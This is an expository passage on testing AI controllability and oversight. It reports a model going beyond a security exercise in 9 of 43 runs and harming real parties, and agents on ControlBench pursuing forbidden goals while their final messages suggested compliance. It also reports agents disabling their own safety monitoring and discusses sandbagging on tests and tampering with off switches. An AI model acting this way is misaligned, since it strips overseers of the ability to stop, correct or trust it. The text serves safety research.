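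Suppose an AI carries out its plan while the overseer allows it to continue. This run shows that the outcome $d$ is possible, but not that the AI can force $d$, because the overseer might have been able to halt it. As long as the overseer allows it to continue, an AI with a working switch produces the same result as one that has disabled its switch. Repeating the run would not distinguish the two AIs, but trying to halt the one with the disabled switch would.

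Failures show even less. If an AI does not bring about $X$ in some run, then the strategy it used does not force $X$, but the AI may have a better one, or it may not have been trying.

| Claim | What one run can do | What would settle the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome $x$ is possible | prove it | a run that ends in $x$ |
| This choice forces $X$ | refute it | a response that defeats the choice, or a trial against every response |
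| Some choice forces $X$ | neither prove nor refute it, in general | one choice that succeeds against every response, or a response that defeats each choice |

The claims that matter most for safety are hard to confirm by testing because they cover everything the AI might do. Examples are "the AI cannot force a breach" and "the overseer can force a shutdown". If the AI keeps running even once after the overseer tries to halt it, that refutes the claim that this method of halting always works. Successful halts prove the claim only if the tester has covered all of the AI's options.

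In a 2026 security test, the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Those nine runs prove that it could take such actions in that setting, but the other 34 are no evidence that it was unable to, since it may have done something else. If each run independently carried the same risk, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had about a 31 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

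Even 43 clean runs would have shown only, with 95 percent confidence, that the model behaves this way in fewer than about 7 percent of runs under the same conditions. An AI that could force a breach but rarely tries would also stay below that rate.

Testers have the same difficulty measuring skills. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR could not find the limit and concluded that it would need more hard tasks. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

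### ControlBench and the willingness to stop

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue that training an AI to behave well does not ensure that anyone can stop it. They call a system controllable if explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain it while it runs, and if it remains as useful as usual without them. Their benchmark, ControlBench, is meant to measure controllability.

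The benchmark has 900 tasks, 150 in each of six categories, including gathering information about internal systems, keeping unauthorized access and evading monitoring. Each task combines an objective, a restriction or stop condition, a forbidden course of action and a criterion for judging the result. Li and colleagues generated candidate tasks with language models, using techniques known to get around safety training. They then filtered the candidates with another model and had people revise and select the final set.

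The tests used one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer ones. It ran in OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets a language model use files, a command line and the web. Each agent worked in an isolated container containing planted fake passwords and keys. One version of the agent had no added safeguards, one had publicly available safety instructions and tools (SafeSkills), and one had a system that selects such tools automatically (AutoSkills). The score is the share of tasks in which the agent completed or materially advanced the forbidden course of action despite the restriction, so a lower score is better.

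| Version | All tasks | Gathering internal information | Keeping unauthorized access |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safeguards | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| SafeSkills | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| AutoSkills | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

The safeguards made little difference, and the small drop may have another cause, since agents without safeguards had 15 minutes per session and up to eight retries, while the others had ten minutes and five retries. In many of the failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction, added cautious language and kept pursuing the forbidden goal by other means. Someone who read only its final message could have thought it had complied.

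ControlBench measures the agent's compliance, not the overseer's power. The restriction is part of the text the agent reads, and the score depends on what the agent then does. Nobody in the test tries to end the agent's process from outside. The researchers presumably could have done so at any time, and the session limit would have stopped the agent whether or not it obeyed. In the terms of the off switch, $\{o\}$ may have been on the experimenters' list throughout, even though the agent failed 63 percent of the tasks. An agent with a perfect score might still be impossible to stop if it ever refused.

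A high score also does not measure what the AI can force, because giving usable advice or planning the next step can count as a failure whether or not the plan would have worked. Many tasks resemble ordinary tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, since one prompt contains both the request and the restriction. An agent may fail such a task because it does not recognize which instruction has authority.

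This weakens the link between the experiment and the paper's thesis. Li and colleagues expect critics to reply that better training will fix these failures, and they answer that controllability concerns what happens when trained behavior is not good enough. But a better-trained model could bring every ControlBench score down to zero without giving anyone a new way to stop it. Their proposed remedy fits the thesis better. They want a separate software layer that checks each tool call before it takes effect and can block, pause or end the agent's work. If the agent could not get around this layer, the overseer would have a guaranteed way to stop it. Li and colleagues have not built the layer and describe it as a target for future designs.

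### Company claims about what models can do

Companies also make broader claims about their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its assessment of misalignment, meaning AI behavior that conflicts with what people intend, with several separate claims about what the models can do, what they tend to do, and what the people around them can prevent. According to the report, the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

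Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

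Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities is a judgment about ability, so, like the statement that an AI cannot force some outcome, it could be true even of a model that wanted to cause harm. The judgment has to be made again for each more capable model, and it needs the kind of upper limit that METR could not get from its 38 tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than it thinks. If a model recognized a test and deliberately underperformed, its failures would show even less about what it can do.

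Testers would struggle to rely instead on evidence about a model's goals. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the tests. Off-switch games can predict when an AI will defer, but only from beliefs and payoffs that nobody can yet measure confidently in a running model.

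Evidence about safeguards is limited because an AI may be able to alter them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A test of what an overseer can force should therefore treat changing the overseer's information as one of the AI's possible actions.

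### What overseers notice and when they can act

An overseer may have the authority to halt a system and a working stop button, yet fail to notice the problem, fail to understand it, or learn of it too late. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, say effective oversight depends on four things: what overseers can know about the system, what they can affect, whether they can keep their attention on the task and act on what they see, and what motivates them. An effectivity function covers what they can affect. Restricting it to uniform strategies, which use only what an agent can see, covers part of what they can know. Even with this restriction, the function leaves out attention and motivation.

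Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors of a university statistics course for three months to see how this work feels over time. The tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used for weekly exercises. Besides their usual teaching and grading, they read anonymous records of the students' conversations with the assistant, and each tutor gave feedback on at least five a week. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave out four questionnaires.

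The tutors found the work tolerable and felt free to do it their own way. But it was repetitive, it gave them little contact with students or one another, and they could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. For the final weeks, the researchers made six changes to the interface. A filter for choosing which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing cases with other tutors gave them a sense of community, but the tutors were still unsure whether their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface cannot make overseers feel they have an impact if they never see how their interventions affect the system and its users.

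The tutors' doubts were reasonable, given how little they could do. They read conversations only after the students had finished them, so they had no control over any particular answer and could not stop a wrong one from reaching a student. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the tutors' feedback before letting it affect students, and the feedback was used to update the assistant only once. The tutors were required to do at least 40 reviews a week in total. If each student had one conversation a week and no two tutors picked the same one, about three quarters of the conversations could have gone unread.

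The study covered only eight people on one course, so it cannot show how common these problems are, and Faas and colleagues do not claim that it does. They studied how the tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they caught, so it is still a conjecture that bored overseers in a riskier setting would miss more. Still, an hour-long laboratory test would be unlikely to reveal any of these complaints.

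Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, think that better working conditions would not be enough for people overseeing AI agents. Their example is a research-group leader whose AI agent sorts messages, drafts replies and schedules meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. At forty items an hour, spending a minute and a half on each would take the whole hour, and the leader might as well answer the mail without the agent. If the leader looks only at overall patterns, the agent is free to work, but some harms build up from many small actions and become visible only afterward.

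They propose that the overseer do more of the work before the agent starts, by writing a "normative agenda" that contains rules, constraints, values and conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back. The agent works within this agenda, and afterward the overseer inspects the records and revises the agenda for the next round. The agenda supplements live intervention, since it determines when the agent has to stop and call the overseer.

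In a game form, this amounts to letting the overseer move first. How much power the overseer gains depends on what enforces the agenda. A rule that blocks the agent from sending confidential files removes one of the agent's options and lets the overseer guarantee something new, whereas an instruction not to send them leaves the agent's options unchanged. A handover condition works like the warning state that protected the off switch over many rounds, but only if it triggers without the agent's cooperation.

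Baum and colleagues name four places where such a scheme can fail. The overseer may specify the wrong agenda, translating it into a form the agent can use may lose something, the agent may not comply, or the inspection may miss what happened. They hold the overseer answerable for the results even when the overseer is not at fault, because the overseer could have taken precautions earlier. This demands more of the overseer than Naumov and Tao's definition of responsibility, which requires that the responsible party had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome. Baum and colleagues' argument is philosophical, and they leave it to future studies to test whether people can write and maintain good agendas.

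### What a test of forcing would need

None of these studies was designed to estimate an effectivity function. The following test would estimate one, and its design is derived from the definitions.

The tester first has to list the possible outcomes and decide how to recognize each one from records that the AI cannot change. Listing "off" as a single outcome is usually too coarse. The list should distinguish a shutdown before the AI finishes a harmful action from one afterward, and a shutdown that leaves essential services running from one that stops them.

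The tester should next search over AI strategies, since a model's usual behavior is only one of them. This includes giving the model goals that conflict with being stopped, training copies of it to resist, and having human experts choose its actions. The tester should also vary the overseer's behavior, using different ways of halting the system, at different moments, by people who are alert and people who are tired or misinformed. Suppose such a test gave the following rates of successful shutdown (the figures are invented).

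| Overseer's procedure | AI does its usual work | AI has orders to finish at any cost | AI tampers with the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the AI a stop message | 98% | 40% | 35% |
| Ends the process from outside | 99% | 99% | 90% |

A test of the AI's usual work alone would make the two procedures look equally good. ControlBench examines something like the top row. To estimate the overseer's power, we take the worst result in each row and then the better of the two rows, which gives 90 percent. If $T$ is the set of procedures tried, $S$ the set of AI strategies tried, and $\hat p(t,s)$ the observed rate of shutdown, the estimate is

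$$\max_{t \in T}\ \min_{s \in S}\ \hat p(t,s).$$

Leaving out a good procedure makes the estimate of the overseer's power too low, and leaving out an effective AI strategy makes it too high. Even with enough runs to make every rate in the table accurate, the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower limit unless one of the two lists is complete. Missing an AI strategy is the more dangerous error, and no algorithm can rule it out for every system in which several agents have separate information and perfect recall. Designers can shorten the search by removing some of the AI's options, for example by putting the process that shuts down the AI on hardware the AI cannot reach.

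The tester should also measure separately whether the halt works and whether overseers would use it. To test the halt, overseers can press the button at random times, whatever the AI is doing. To test the overseers, the tester can plant faults in their ordinary work without warning and record how many they notice and how long they take to respond. If halting works 99 times in 100 but overseers notice only half of the faults in time, the system stops in time for about half of them. The tester should keep planting faults for months, because overseers may become less alert over time.
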